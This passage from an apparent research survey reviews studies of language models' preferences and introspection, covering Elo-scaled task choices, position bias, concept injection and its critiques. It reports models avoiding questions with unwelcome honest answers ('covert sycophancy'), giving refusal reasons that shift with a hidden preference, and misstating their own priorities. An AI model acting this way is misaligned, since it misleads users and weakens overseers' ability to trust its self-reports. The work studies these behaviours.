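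The evidence also divides into stated and revealed preferences. A stated preference is what a model says it values or would choose when its answer has no consequences. A revealed preference is what it chooses when the choice has consequences, such as having to do the task it picks.

### From choices to a scale

Most studies show the model two options at a time and make it pick one. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical method, then gives each option a strength *s* that best explains all the picks:

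P(*i* over *j*) = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)

Researchers often convert the strengths into Elo points, the scale on which chess players are ranked, with *R* = 400 log₁₀ *s*. If option *i* is *d* points ahead of option *j*, then

P(*i* over *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

When two options have the same score, the model picks each half the time. A 200-point gap means a 76 per cent chance of picking the higher-scoring option, and a 600-point gap means 97 per cent. Only the gaps between scores matter, so a high score doesn't show that the model wants to do a task, since it may just dislike the others more.

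Many models also favour an option because it comes first, or because it comes second. Suppose an agent picks the invitations 90 per cent of the time when they come first and 50 per cent when they come second. The odds of picking them are then 9 to 1 when they come first and 1 to 1 when they come second. A 3 to 1 preference for invitations, combined with a 3 to 1 bias for the first position, explains both results (3 × 3 = 9 and 3 ÷ 3 = 1). Without the bias, the agent would pick the invitations 75 per cent of the time. Researchers can estimate the bias along with the strength of each preference, or average over both orders, which here gives 70 per cent.

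A scale gives each option a score even if the agent's choices are circular. For example, an agent might always choose invitations over spreadsheets, spreadsheets over translation, and translation over invitations. Bradley-Terry would give all three the same score, as if the agent were indifferent. Researchers therefore use the raw choices to count how many sets of three options are circular, including every set whose pairs the agent has compared. Random choices would make a quarter of the sets circular, because two of the eight possible results of three comparisons are circular.

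Circular preferences can cost an agent money. Suppose this agent has the invitations job and can swap jobs for one credit. It prefers translation to invitations, spreadsheets to translation, and invitations to spreadsheets, so it pays for three swaps in turn. It now has the job it started with and three fewer credits, and its preferences still give it a reason to repeat the cycle. The agent will make these swaps only if each one is worth a credit to it. It could also notice the pattern and stop if it reviewed its trades, unless the earlier ones had dropped out of its context.

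### Preferences about imagined outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500 imagined ones, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. Larger models chose more consistently, and in the largest ones fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three outcomes produced circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A).

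The researchers also found an explanation for some position bias. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever came first. It always took the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and always took the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Picking the first option seems to have been how GPT-4o expressed indifference when the question gave it no other way to.

These are stated preferences, since GPT-4o never received the car or the money.

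### Choosing a task and then doing it

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had each model work on the tasks it chose. They tested 20 models from ten developers, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each trial, the model wrote its choice on the first line and then started the task.

In the first of three designs, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as converting 40 or 80 temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The other tedious jobs were sorting words and writing Roman numerals, and the creative ones were writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke meanings for acronyms. At the same output length, models usually chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, which a preference for writing less would not explain alone. This difference tended to be larger in more capable models.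 Its correlation with a general index of ability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that don't, though the second correlation isn't statistically significant.

The second design gave a model two questions and let it choose which one to answer. The researchers took 180 questions from the website Quora and added 20 "leisure" questions. They made these by letting models write whatever they liked, then having a model write a question that would prompt a similar text. Nearly every model liked the leisure questions best, followed by requests to explain a concept and to solve a technical problem. All 20 models avoided ethical judgements and product recommendations. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite categories was typically over 600 points. The models may have liked the leisure questions partly for their phrasing, because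 an AI wrote them and people wrote the others, although the researchers told the AI to imitate Quora's messy style.

Using a larger set of 514 questions, Wang and colleagues estimated how individual features of a question changed its score. Questions scored 310 points lower if the user would probably not want to hear the honest answer. All else equal, a model would choose such a question over an ordinary one only about one time in seven. Obscene questions scored 463 points lower. The researchers call the avoidance of unwelcome truths "covert sycophancy", because the model avoids having to disappoint the user rather than flattering them. The effect appeared in all 20 models. Its interpretation is less certain because the models labelled the questions themselves and often disagreed about the labels. A wish to spare someone's feelings would also lead to the same choices.

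The third design used GDPval, a collection of realistic tasks from 44 occupations. The researchers stopped the work after 300 tokens to save money, but the models didn't know this when they chose tasks. The models tended to prefer professional, scientific and technical work and to avoid real estate, retail and finance.

The models had similar preferences, with a median correlation between two models' rankings of 0.79 for categories of question and 0.53 for sectors of work. More capable models also had fewer circular preferences. For the Quora questions, the correlation between ability and the share of circular preferences was −0.67. Part of this relationship comes from position bias, which was worst in weaker models. In the occupational tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by 257 to 1. Without the strongly biased models, the correlation for the Quora questions was −0.60, but for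 the occupational tasks it fell to −0.25 and was no longer significant. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all the models, because circular choices are incoherent whatever causes them. Including all the models is reasonable for predicting how an agent will behave, but it makes the result weaker evidence that capable models have better-ordered preferences.

The experiment doesn't show whether the models know they have these preferences. Each model stated a choice and immediately acted on it, and nobody asked it in a separate conversation whether it dislikes tedious work or avoids unwelcome truths. Even a correct answer might only describe AI models in general, because the models' preferences are so similar.

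Occupations would make a better test, because the models agree less about them. Free-time activities would also make a better test. When the researchers gave the models a computer and let them do as they liked, GPT 5.4 read astronomy news, while Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew mathematical pictures. A tester could ask each model beforehand what it would do, then check whether its prediction matches its own behaviour better than it matches the other models' behaviour.

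### When a model may decline to choose

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared what models say with what they choose. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, in the abstract, and ranked the values by how often the models preferred each. They then gave the models 3,000 written dilemmas in which these values conflict, and made a second ranking from the choices. They call the second ranking revealed, but the choices had no consequences for the models, so it is closer to a stated preference in a concrete situation.

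When the models had to pick a side at both stages, the correlation between the rankings varied widely, and for Llama 3.1 405B it was about 0.2. When the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing values in the abstract, but not in the dilemmas, Llama's correlation rose to about 0.7, and most other models' correlations rose too. When they could give these answers at both stages, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

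Both changes arose because Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings. In the abstract comparisons, between 48 and 100 per cent of a model's answers were neutral. Removing them left only the comparisons in which the model gave a definite answer, and these matched its later choices better. In the dilemmas, some models answered "depends" nearly every time. If a model does this in 95 per cent of 3,000 dilemmas, only 150 choices remain to rank 16 values, so the ranking is mostly noise. In such cases, a correlation near zero doesn't mean that the model acts against its stated values.

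A single figure for the gap between a model's stated preferences and its choices means little unless readers know which answers the model could give. A self-report that includes "it depends" may be more accurate than one that doesn't, although it scores worse if the tester wants a complete ranking.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking in its system prompt before giving it the dilemmas. This rarely brought the model's choices closer to the ranking and often moved them further away, as it did for every Claude model. Including a model's stated values in its prompt evidently isn't enough to make it follow them.

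### Stated costs and actual decisions

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked models for something more exact: how bad one kind of mistake is compared with another. Their models decided whether patients had a condition such as diabetes or heart disease. They could diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. If *p* is the model's probability that the patient is ill, the expected costs are

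diagnose: (1 − *p*) × *c*(false alarm)

rule out: *p* × *c*(missed illness)

defer: *c*(deferral)

A coherent decision-maker takes the option with the lowest expected penalty. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.3 for a deferral. If the probability of illness is *p* = 0.05, ruling it out has an expected penalty of 0.2, which is the lowest available. If the model reports a penalty of 20 for a missed illness, the expected penalty of ruling it out becomes 1, so the model ought to defer. A model that reports 20 and still rules the illness out has misdescribed its own priorities.

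The researchers asked for the probability and the decision in separate prompts, then worked out which costs best explained the decisions. They also asked each model which costs it would use, both in general and for particular patients. The table shows how often the model's actual decision was the best one under each set of costs.

| | Costs stated in general | Costs stated for the patient | Costs fitted to its decisions |
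|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |

The models were fairly coherent, judging by their fitted costs, but most described their priorities poorly when stating their costs. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched its own stated costs less often than it would have by choosing randomly among the three options. Models often exaggerated how much worse a missed illness is than a false alarm.

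The fitted costs had an advantage because the researchers chose them to explain these same decisions. In some settings, the models also deferred almost every time. A deferral cost near zero explains such decisions well, but that doesn't show that the model weighed the risks.

The priorities also shifted with the prompt. When the prompt included the model's own earlier probability estimate, GPT-5 with high reasoning became perfectly consistent with a set of fitted penalties, but models acted as if deferring carried a larger penalty than before. A self-report that was accurate before this change could therefore have been wrong after it. Telling the models which penalties to use usually moved their decisions in the right direction, though often too far or not far enough. GPT-5's decisions moved in the wrong direction in 12.5 per cent of the settings with high reasoning and 25 per cent with minimal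 reasoning.

Other studies also find mismatches between models' self-reports and their behaviour. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compares models' self-ratings on personality traits with their behaviour in test situations. For several traits, models that agreed more strongly with a statement about themselves tended to act on it less. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses models' answers to direct questions to predict their choices in the last round of economic games, where there is no later round to plan for. The most consistent prediction error concerned how much money the model itself would get.

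The form of the question also affects how well models' answers match their behaviour. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models in which of two situations a behaviour was more likely, instead of how often it occurred, the correlation between answers and behaviour rose from 0.04 to 0.22. This may be because a model can answer a comparison without acknowledging any particular rate of misbehaviour.

### From preference to advice and effort

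A model's preference matters more to users if it affects the model's other work. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues tested this at the UK AI Security Institute with five unnamed frontier models and 72 possible donation recipients. Each model compared the recipients in pairs and also ranked half of them directly. The two rankings had a correlation of at least 0.91, so the models' preferences were stable across the two methods.

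When the models advised users where to donate in separate conversations, their advice closely matched their preferences, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. This isn't very surprising, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are similar questions. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they liked less.

Three of the models gave different reasons for refusing depending on how much they favoured the recipient. They cited a need to stay neutral in 27 to 30 per cent of refusals involving their least preferred recipients, but in only 1 or 2 per cent of those involving their favourites. With favourites, they nearly always said that the decision was a personal one for the user. A user who saw only one such refusal could not tell that the model's preference had affected the explanation.

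Preferences had little effect on how well the models performed. In a reading test where correct answers would earn money for a recipient, two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred and one did slightly worse. One of the two that did better scored 89.5 per cent for its most preferred recipient and 88.9 per cent for its least preferred. On agentic tasks, Slama and colleagues found no significant effect, but they had too few trials to detect a small one.

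Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested more directly whether models' preferences affect their effort. They first had seven models choose between outcomes such as saving people of different nationalities or passing different policies. Scores based on these choices predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their text won. Three AI judges compared texts written for a highly ranked outcome with texts written for a low-ranked one, without knowing which was which.

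| Comparison | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51% |
| Strong appeal to do well against no appeal | 77% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 41% |

A result of 51 per cent is no different from chance. The models were able to write better, since a strong appeal improved their work, and the judges could recognise the improvement. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't lead to better texts than a competition with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays didn't help either.

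Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's choices between pairs of outcomes don't show desires that motivate it in other situations. A reader of the related post *Do LLMs have desires* objected that in another study, models' reports of their motivation matched their choices. The reply was that those models had rated different tasks, and that a model which says it would like a task may in effect be predicting that it will do the task well. Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and varied only the reward.

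Their result doesn't rule out that models have preferences. A professional translator may care far more about one charity than another and still translate equally carefully for both. Slama and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may similarly make models work well whoever benefits. Whether or not models have preferences, users can't infer how hard a model will work from a correct report of what it would choose.

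### Whose preferences are they?

A sceptic can explain much of this without assuming that models have preferences. A model that is forced to choose will give an answer even if it has no view, and Mahajan and colleagues found that many models take a neutral option when they can. In Yamin and colleagues' study of medical decisions, small changes to the prompt also changed the models' priorities.

The best reply is that rankings caused by accidents of wording should change when the wording does. Mazeika and colleagues repeated their questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with different labels, phrasings and typing errors, and got closely matching rankings. Averaging over both orders of the options also made the fitted scores better at predicting choices not used in the fitting, which supports their idea that a model with no preference picks the option in a fixed position. *Models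 have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports that one model's task preferences had a correlation of 0.94 between the original experiment and a repeat. A simple formula applied to the model's activations could predict which tasks it liked.

A harder objection to answer is that the preferences belong to a character the model plays. When Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as various politicians, its rankings as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while its rankings as Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. The same weights can therefore produce very different preferences, and the helpful assistant may be another role.

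Wang and colleagues reply that a helpful assistant shouldn't mind tedious work, which many users want AI to do and training often rewards. They think such preferences emerged without anyone intending them. But models learn from a great deal of text in which people complain about tedious work, so the aversion could come from pretraining. Versions of the models from before post-training would help settle this, but the researchers had no access to them.

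Users may not care much whose preferences an agent reports. A self-report is useful to them if it matches what the agent will choose in its assigned role. But the report could stop being true when that role changes, for instance when a company gives the same model a new system prompt.

### What developers measure

Some developers test a model's preferences before releasing it and publish the results in a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. *Do LLMs have stable preferences* explains that in the card for Claude 4, Anthropic scored tasks on an Elo scale and included the option of opting out. Elo scores normally show only how options compare with each other, but opting out has a score of zero here, so a negative score means that the model would usually rather opt out than do the task.

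Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, includes an assessment of the model's welfare. *Task Preferences*, a summary of part of it, describes how Claude models chose between pairs of tasks drawn from a set of 3,600 artificial ones. For all the models tested, the best predictors of these choices were how helpful, harmless and difficult a task was. Mythos Preview favoured difficult tasks more than any other model tested, and was the first to show a significant preference for tasks that allowed a lot of independence. According to *Section 5* of the same summary, its expressed preferences were also correlated with patterns in its activations that represent emotions.

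Wang and colleagues note that such cards cover only Claude models and five features of a task, including agency and urgency. The cards would therefore miss an aversion to tedious work or unwelcome truths.

Critics worry more about what the models say in interviews. *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare* observes that Claude Opus 4.7 answers questions about its welfare as if it had been trained to answer them. In July 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about the next generation in *Claude Opus 5*. He wrote that it seems better at giving the right answers to test questions, so good scores may not mean that anything else has improved. If a developer trains a model to sound content, the model will give contented answers whatever it would choose. A developer is less likely to coach a model's choices between ordinary tasks by accident, because it is seldom obvious which answer the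 tester wants.

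## Detecting and reporting its own internal states

When a model says it is content, researchers have no independent record of its internal state to check the answer against. They can get around this by putting a known state into the model. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced this method, called concept injection, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025). An experimenter adds the activation pattern of a concept such as bread to a running model, then asks the model whether it notices anything. The prompt is the same with or without an injection, so the model can't get the answer from the wording of the question or from what it has read about AI.

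### How concept injection works

A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer adds its results to the activations that it passes on to the next. To find the pattern for bread, Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer, just before the reply. The same prompt with many other words gave an average to subtract:

*v* = *a*(bread) − average *a*(other words)

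Here *a* stands for the recorded activations and *v* for the pattern that remains, which is mostly specific to bread. In the experiment itself, the researcher changes the activations *h* at that layer to

*h* + *α* · *v*

where *α* is the strength of the injection. Real models have thousands of activations per token at each layer, but suppose there were only three. If "bread" gives (5, 2, 1) and the other words average (4, 2, 3), the pattern is (1, 0, −2). At strength 2, the researcher adds (2, 0, −4) at every token from just before the question to the end of the reply.

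The prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's network and will do so in only some trials. It then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The order matters because injecting the concept of bread makes a model more likely to write about bread, and the model could then infer the injection from its own reply. In one failed trial, the model first denied detecting anything, then wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence where it made no sense, and only then reported an injected thought.

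### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey says that a model shows introspective awareness if its description of an internal state meets four criteria, including accuracy, grounding and internality. A description is grounded if it would change when the state changed. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is accurate, but its description isn't grounded if it learned the phrase in training and never examined its own structure. Internality requires the state to influence the description from inside the model. A model that rereads its own strange replies and concludes that someone has manipulated it doesn't meet this criterion.

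The last criterion is metacognitive representation, which means that the model must represent the state as its own, such as "a thought about bread". The model biased towards the word "love" lacked such a representation.

Concept injection tests grounding directly, because the researcher changes the state and sees whether the description changes. The rule about the order of the reply addresses internality. Lindsey offers only indirect evidence for a metacognitive representation. An impulse to say "bread" doesn't answer whether the model detects an injected thought, so a model that says "yes" seems to need a further step of registering that something is unusual. Most later criticism concerns this inference, since an injection might turn a "no" into a "yes" in other ways.

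### What the Claude models noticed

Lindsey tested nine Claude models with 50 randomly chosen words. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20 per cent of trials at the most favourable injection layer and strength. None of the publicly released models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. That result would be unlikely if the true false-alarm rate were above 3 per cent.

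Opus 4.1 detected injected concepts best when they were injected about two-thirds of the way through its layers. Injections in later layers sometimes made it mention the concept without recognising an injection. After a weak injection, it usually reported nothing unusual. Very strong injections overwhelmed it. After an injection of "dust", it claimed to see a speck of dust, and at higher strengths it often wrote nonsense. Sometimes it denied detecting anything even though the concept plainly affected its words. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it followed its denial by saying that the ocean remained calm.

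Several controls rule out simple explanations. Injections didn't make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions that it would normally answer "no". The model might also have claimed a detection just to talk about the concept, so Lindsey tried a version of the prompt that invited it to name a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

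The success rate depends heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, an injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only two of the 50 replies gave any sign that the model had recognised the concept. An agent at work would rarely have a prompt telling it what to look for.

Lindsey also injected a word while the model read an unrelated sentence. All the models did better than chance at both naming the word they were "thinking about" and copying out the sentence exactly, so the injection hadn't replaced what they read. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) applies the same idea to models that process images. A model succeeds only if it reports the injected concept as something it thought and not as something it saw.

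### Recalling what it meant to say

In a separate experiment, Lindsey tested whether models use earlier activations to judge if they meant to say something. Lindsey asked the model what word came to mind as it read a sentence unrelated to bread, then filled in "bread" as the model's answer. When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident.

Lindsey then repeated the conversation but injected the pattern for bread at the earlier sentence, before the false answer. The model accepted "bread" as its own word more often, and sometimes made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting the pattern for a random word didn't have this effect, and neither did injecting the one for bread after the answer. The model therefore seems to check its answer against an earlier record of what it was about to say.

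The self-report in this experiment is false, because the model never chose the word. It is still good evidence of grounding, since the report changes with the internal state it is supposed to describe. It also shows how an agent with some introspective ability can be wrong about itself when someone else has altered its internal state. The effect was strongest at a layer slightly past the middle of Opus 4.1 and absent at the layer that worked best for detecting thoughts. Lindsey concludes that the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

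Models can also change some of their activations on request. When Lindsey told Opus 4.1 to think about aquariums while copying an unrelated sentence, its activations resembled their pattern for aquariums more than when it was told not to think about them. The resemblance faded to its normal level by the final layer, so it had almost no effect on the words the model wrote. Lindsey notes that this kind of control may not require introspective awareness.

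### Noticing without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that when a model names a concept correctly, it usually didn't get the name by reading its own state, even though a correct name looks like strong evidence that it did. They repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. The table gives the rates at each model's best layer, among replies coherent enough to score.

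| | Qwen3 235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detected an injection | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Detected it and named the concept | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| "Apple" as a share of wrong names | 74.8% | 21.3% |

"Apple" was the most common wrong guess in both models, and "dog" also ranked high. If the models had some access to the content of the injection, their wrong guesses should be related to it. For example, a model injected with "bread" might guess "toast". Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. A version of Claude Opus 4 that reported thoughts when Lindsey had injected nothing also gave "apple" as one of its two most common answers.

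Lederman and Mahowald propose that the models detect a disturbance and then guess its content. The guess is sometimes right because the injection itself makes the correct word more likely. Three further experiments support this. In the first, they replaced the model's previous turn, "Ok.", with the concept word, such as "Bread." For Qwen, this raised correct naming at one layer from 6 to 24 per cent, while the largest rise in detection at any layer was from 23 to 34 per cent.

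When they stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen still detected it about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often at the middle and later layers. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, and correct ones came later, after about 43 words at one layer. This is what one would expect if the injection needs time to push the reply away from "apple".

Claude may detect injections more often than the 20 per cent figure suggests, because Lindsey counted a trial as a failure if the model noticed the injection but named the wrong concept. But naming the right concept adds less evidence of introspection than it seems to, because the injection makes the model more likely to say that word anyway.

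Detection itself isn't very reliable. At one of the better settings, Qwen also claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29 per cent of trials with an injection, and in 16 per cent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it reported an injection into another model as often as one into itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore rely on the layers where reports about itself were clearly more common. From these, they conclude that the models do seem able to introspect, in the limited sense of noticing that something is wrong.

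### A general push towards "yes"

In a small model, the bias towards "yes" explains all of the apparent detection of injections. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B detected an injection at a given sentence. It measured the difference between the model's scores for "YES" and "NO", which is the logarithm of the odds of "YES" against "NO". Without an injection the difference was −3.96, so the model favoured "NO" by about 52 to 1. A strong injection in the first layer raised the difference by 3.19 on average. When any rise above this baseline counted as a detection, the model's accuracy was 97 per cent.

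The same injection raised the difference by 3.22 when the researchers asked questions like "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two increases were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999. The injection made "yes" more likely whatever the question was. Adding the average shift of 3.19 to the starting difference of −3.96 still gives a negative number, so a model with that shift would have kept answering "NO". The post *Introspection or entropy?* applies a similar check to other open models and concludes that they don't meet its two conditions for introspection.

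This doesn't carry over directly to larger models. Opus 4.1 passed Lindsey's check with unrelated questions. Lederman and Mahowald found that injections made Qwen and the large Llama model less likely to answer "yes" to simple questions whose answer is clearly "no". But they found false agreement when the question resembled the injection prompt, as with the cow, so a control with only simple factual questions may miss part of the bias.

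### Finding the injection

A better test is to ask a question that can't be answered with "yes". Hahami and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them and asked which one. They moved the injection through all ten positions, so a preference for a particular number couldn't help. At the best setting, the model picked the right sentence 88 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by guessing. In another task, it had to say which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, and it was right up to 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

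The model closed about 87 per cent of the gap between guessing and a perfect score when it located an injection, and 66 per cent when it compared the strengths of two injections. These results don't show that strength is easier to report than location, although an earlier version of the paper was titled *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*. The model's accuracy at comparing strengths also depended on how far apart they were, and was higher for injections of 3 and 7 than for injections of 3 and 5.

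Both abilities appeared only when the researchers injected the concept into the first few layers. Hahami and colleagues suggest that later layers need time to pass the signal on to the answer before the model's normal processing weakens it.

Other researchers have found similar results. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) had three models with 4 to 12 billion weights choose which of ten words carried an injection. All three did better than guessing, even when the position labels were shuffled. When the researchers replaced one of the words with the concept's name and injected nothing, the models rarely picked it, so an unusual word in the text can't explain the result. A commenter on *skepticism about introspection in llms* describes a version with five sentences in which larger models were more accurate.

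These tasks give the clearest evidence that models have some privileged access, because an observer with only the text cannot know which sentence the researcher altered. The tasks are weaker evidence that models have a metacognitive representation of their own states. If the altered sentence attracts more of the model's attention than the others, its number may become the most likely answer without any such representation.

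It is less clear whether models can tell kinds of disturbance apart. When Lindsey tried random patterns, which don't correspond to any concept, Opus 4.1 detected them only at a much higher strength, and then in 9 of 100 trials. This suggests that detection depends on the kind of pattern as well as its size. The concepts the model named seemed arbitrary, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania".

Such comparisons are easy to get wrong because the same nominal strength can produce injections of very different sizes. In one model tested in *Did I See It or Think It?*, the concept patterns were about twenty times as long at layer 41 as at layer 21. (A pattern's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.) *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) therefore scales both concept patterns and random ones to the model's own activations. A strength of 1 adds a pattern as long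 as the activations for a typical token, and a strength of 4 adds one four times as long. Two injections of equal length may still affect the model differently.

### Tampering or an odd prompt?

A model that says "I detect an injected thought" might have noticed tampering with its activations, or it might just have noticed that something is odd. Lindsey's experiment couldn't distinguish the two, because something was odd in exactly the trials where the activations were tampered with. To separate them, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials with a "gaslight" prompt, which told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. They didn't change the model's activations in these trials.

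Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B first reproduced Lindsey's pattern, raising few false alarms in normal trials and detecting a fair number of injections. Singh and colleagues point out that if this counted as introspection, Llama would be substantially more introspective than the Claude model. But Llama and Qwen also frequently reported an injected thought after the gaslight prompt.

That mistake is partly excusable, because a model that has just read that it is obsessed with bread is in an unusual state, and its only other option was to say that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and mostly answered that someone had manipulated its activations, while Qwen mostly answered that nobody had interfered.

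The models' reports may still depend on their internal states. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from, much as people can notice a tune in their head without knowing where they heard it. They conclude that success in the original experiment doesn't show that a model recognises tampering with its activations, but they don't conclude that models lack introspection. They expect that training could teach models to separate the two kinds of interference.

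Odd text doesn't always lead to a false report. When Lederman and Mahowald had two models say "Bread." for no reason, neither claimed an injection unless there was one. Their models were larger, and a stray word is much less intrusive than an instruction to be obsessed, so the two results don't conflict. A model might make false reports only when the oddity is strong enough, and varying how intrusive the prompt is would show where they begin.

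Singh and colleagues also think that even a perfect score with three options would not be enough to show real self-monitoring. A simple rule could report tampering whenever the activations became unusually large. It would be accurate and depend on the internal state, but nobody would say it reflects on that state. Telling such a rule apart from self-monitoring requires evidence of how the model arrives at its answer.

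### Labels that the text gives away

Some tests of introspection don't alter the model. Li Ji-An and colleagues gave models short descriptions of actions, such as telling a baby that you love or hate her. Each description had a label that the researchers had calculated from the model's activations as it read the text. After seeing a series of labeled examples, the model had to predict the label for a new description. Success seemed to show that the model had access to its own activations.

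Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the same examples, using only the numbers that represent the input words before the first layer processes them. It matched or beat the models. The labels followed properties of the text, so a model could learn them as an ordinary classification task. When the researchers based the labels on an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the models did little better than always choosing the more common label.

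The same problem affected a test of conflicting beliefs. In this test, a model reads a text that contradicts something it has learned, for example by naming Rome as the capital of France. It then has to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly its activations favour the learned answer, Paris. Gemma 3 27B was right 48 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for a classifier given only the two place names (here, "France" and "Rome"), perhaps because models favour learned facts more strongly when they concern places that come up often.

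A model that fails to predict an arbitrary direction may still have access to more meaningful ones. But an outsider can infer the meaningful ones from the text, so predicting them correctly doesn't show privileged access. Concept injection and the location tasks avoid this problem because the text contains no trace of the injection.

### From signal to answer

A model can also detect an injection internally but answer that it didn't. In *Latent Introspection*, Kulveit and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into an earlier part of a conversation with a Qwen model of 32 billion weights, then asked whether it detected an injection. It almost always answered no. They then used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to estimate roughly what the model would output if it stopped there. This showed clear signs of detection, which weakened in the last layers.

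Lederman and Mahowald found the same pattern in the larger models. In trials where the model denied an injection, the odds of "yes" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials without an injection, then fell again towards the final layers. Counting "yes" answers therefore underestimates how often a model's activations register the injection.

When Kulveit and colleagues added accurate information to the prompt about how introspection in AI might work, the model's detection of injected concepts rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model also got better at identifying which of nine concepts had been injected. The information its choice gave about the injected concept rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely. Always choosing correctly among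 nine equally likely concepts would give about 3.17 bits, so the model had some information about the content but was often wrong.

This seems to contradict the idea that models only guess the content. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the experiment doesn't show whether the model recognises the concept or the injection just makes the right word more likely when the model has to choose from a list. In the second case, information about the concept persists in the model, but the model doesn't recognise it as its own thought.

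The model evidently didn't need correct instructions on how to examine itself. In a post about the paper, *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, the researchers report that vague, poetic and technically wrong descriptions produced shifts similar to those from the accurate prompt. The prompts may have made the model more likely to say "yes", which let an existing signal determine the answer.

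Singh and colleagues also cite work proposing a mechanism for the denials as a first step towards the evidence they want. In this account, the model contains features, or patterns of activation with a specific role, that promote "No" as the default answer. An injection activates other features in the layers just after it, and these suppress the first group. The model then reports the injection because its usual denial is gone.

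A default "No" that switches off when something is odd would explain both the lack of false alarms and the denials. Without an injection, nothing suppresses the default. After a weak injection, the evidence reaches the later layers but isn't strong enough to change the answer. This explanation is less informative about whether the model represents its own state, since such a default could also be a fairly simple rule.

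### Trained denials

Post-training seems to create the ability to report injections, but it can also suppress the reports. None of the purely pretrained models Lindsey tested detected injections more often than it raised false alarms. But some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in such exercises after their normal post-training. Versions trained to avoid refusals sometimes did better, although some raised many false alarms.

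Developers often train models to deny having thoughts or feelings. A model trained this way may answer "no" when asked about an injected thought because of the word "thought", whatever its activations contain. Researchers can weaken this tendency by removing the activation pattern that makes a model refuse requests, which substantially improved detection of injected thoughts in the work on the default "No".

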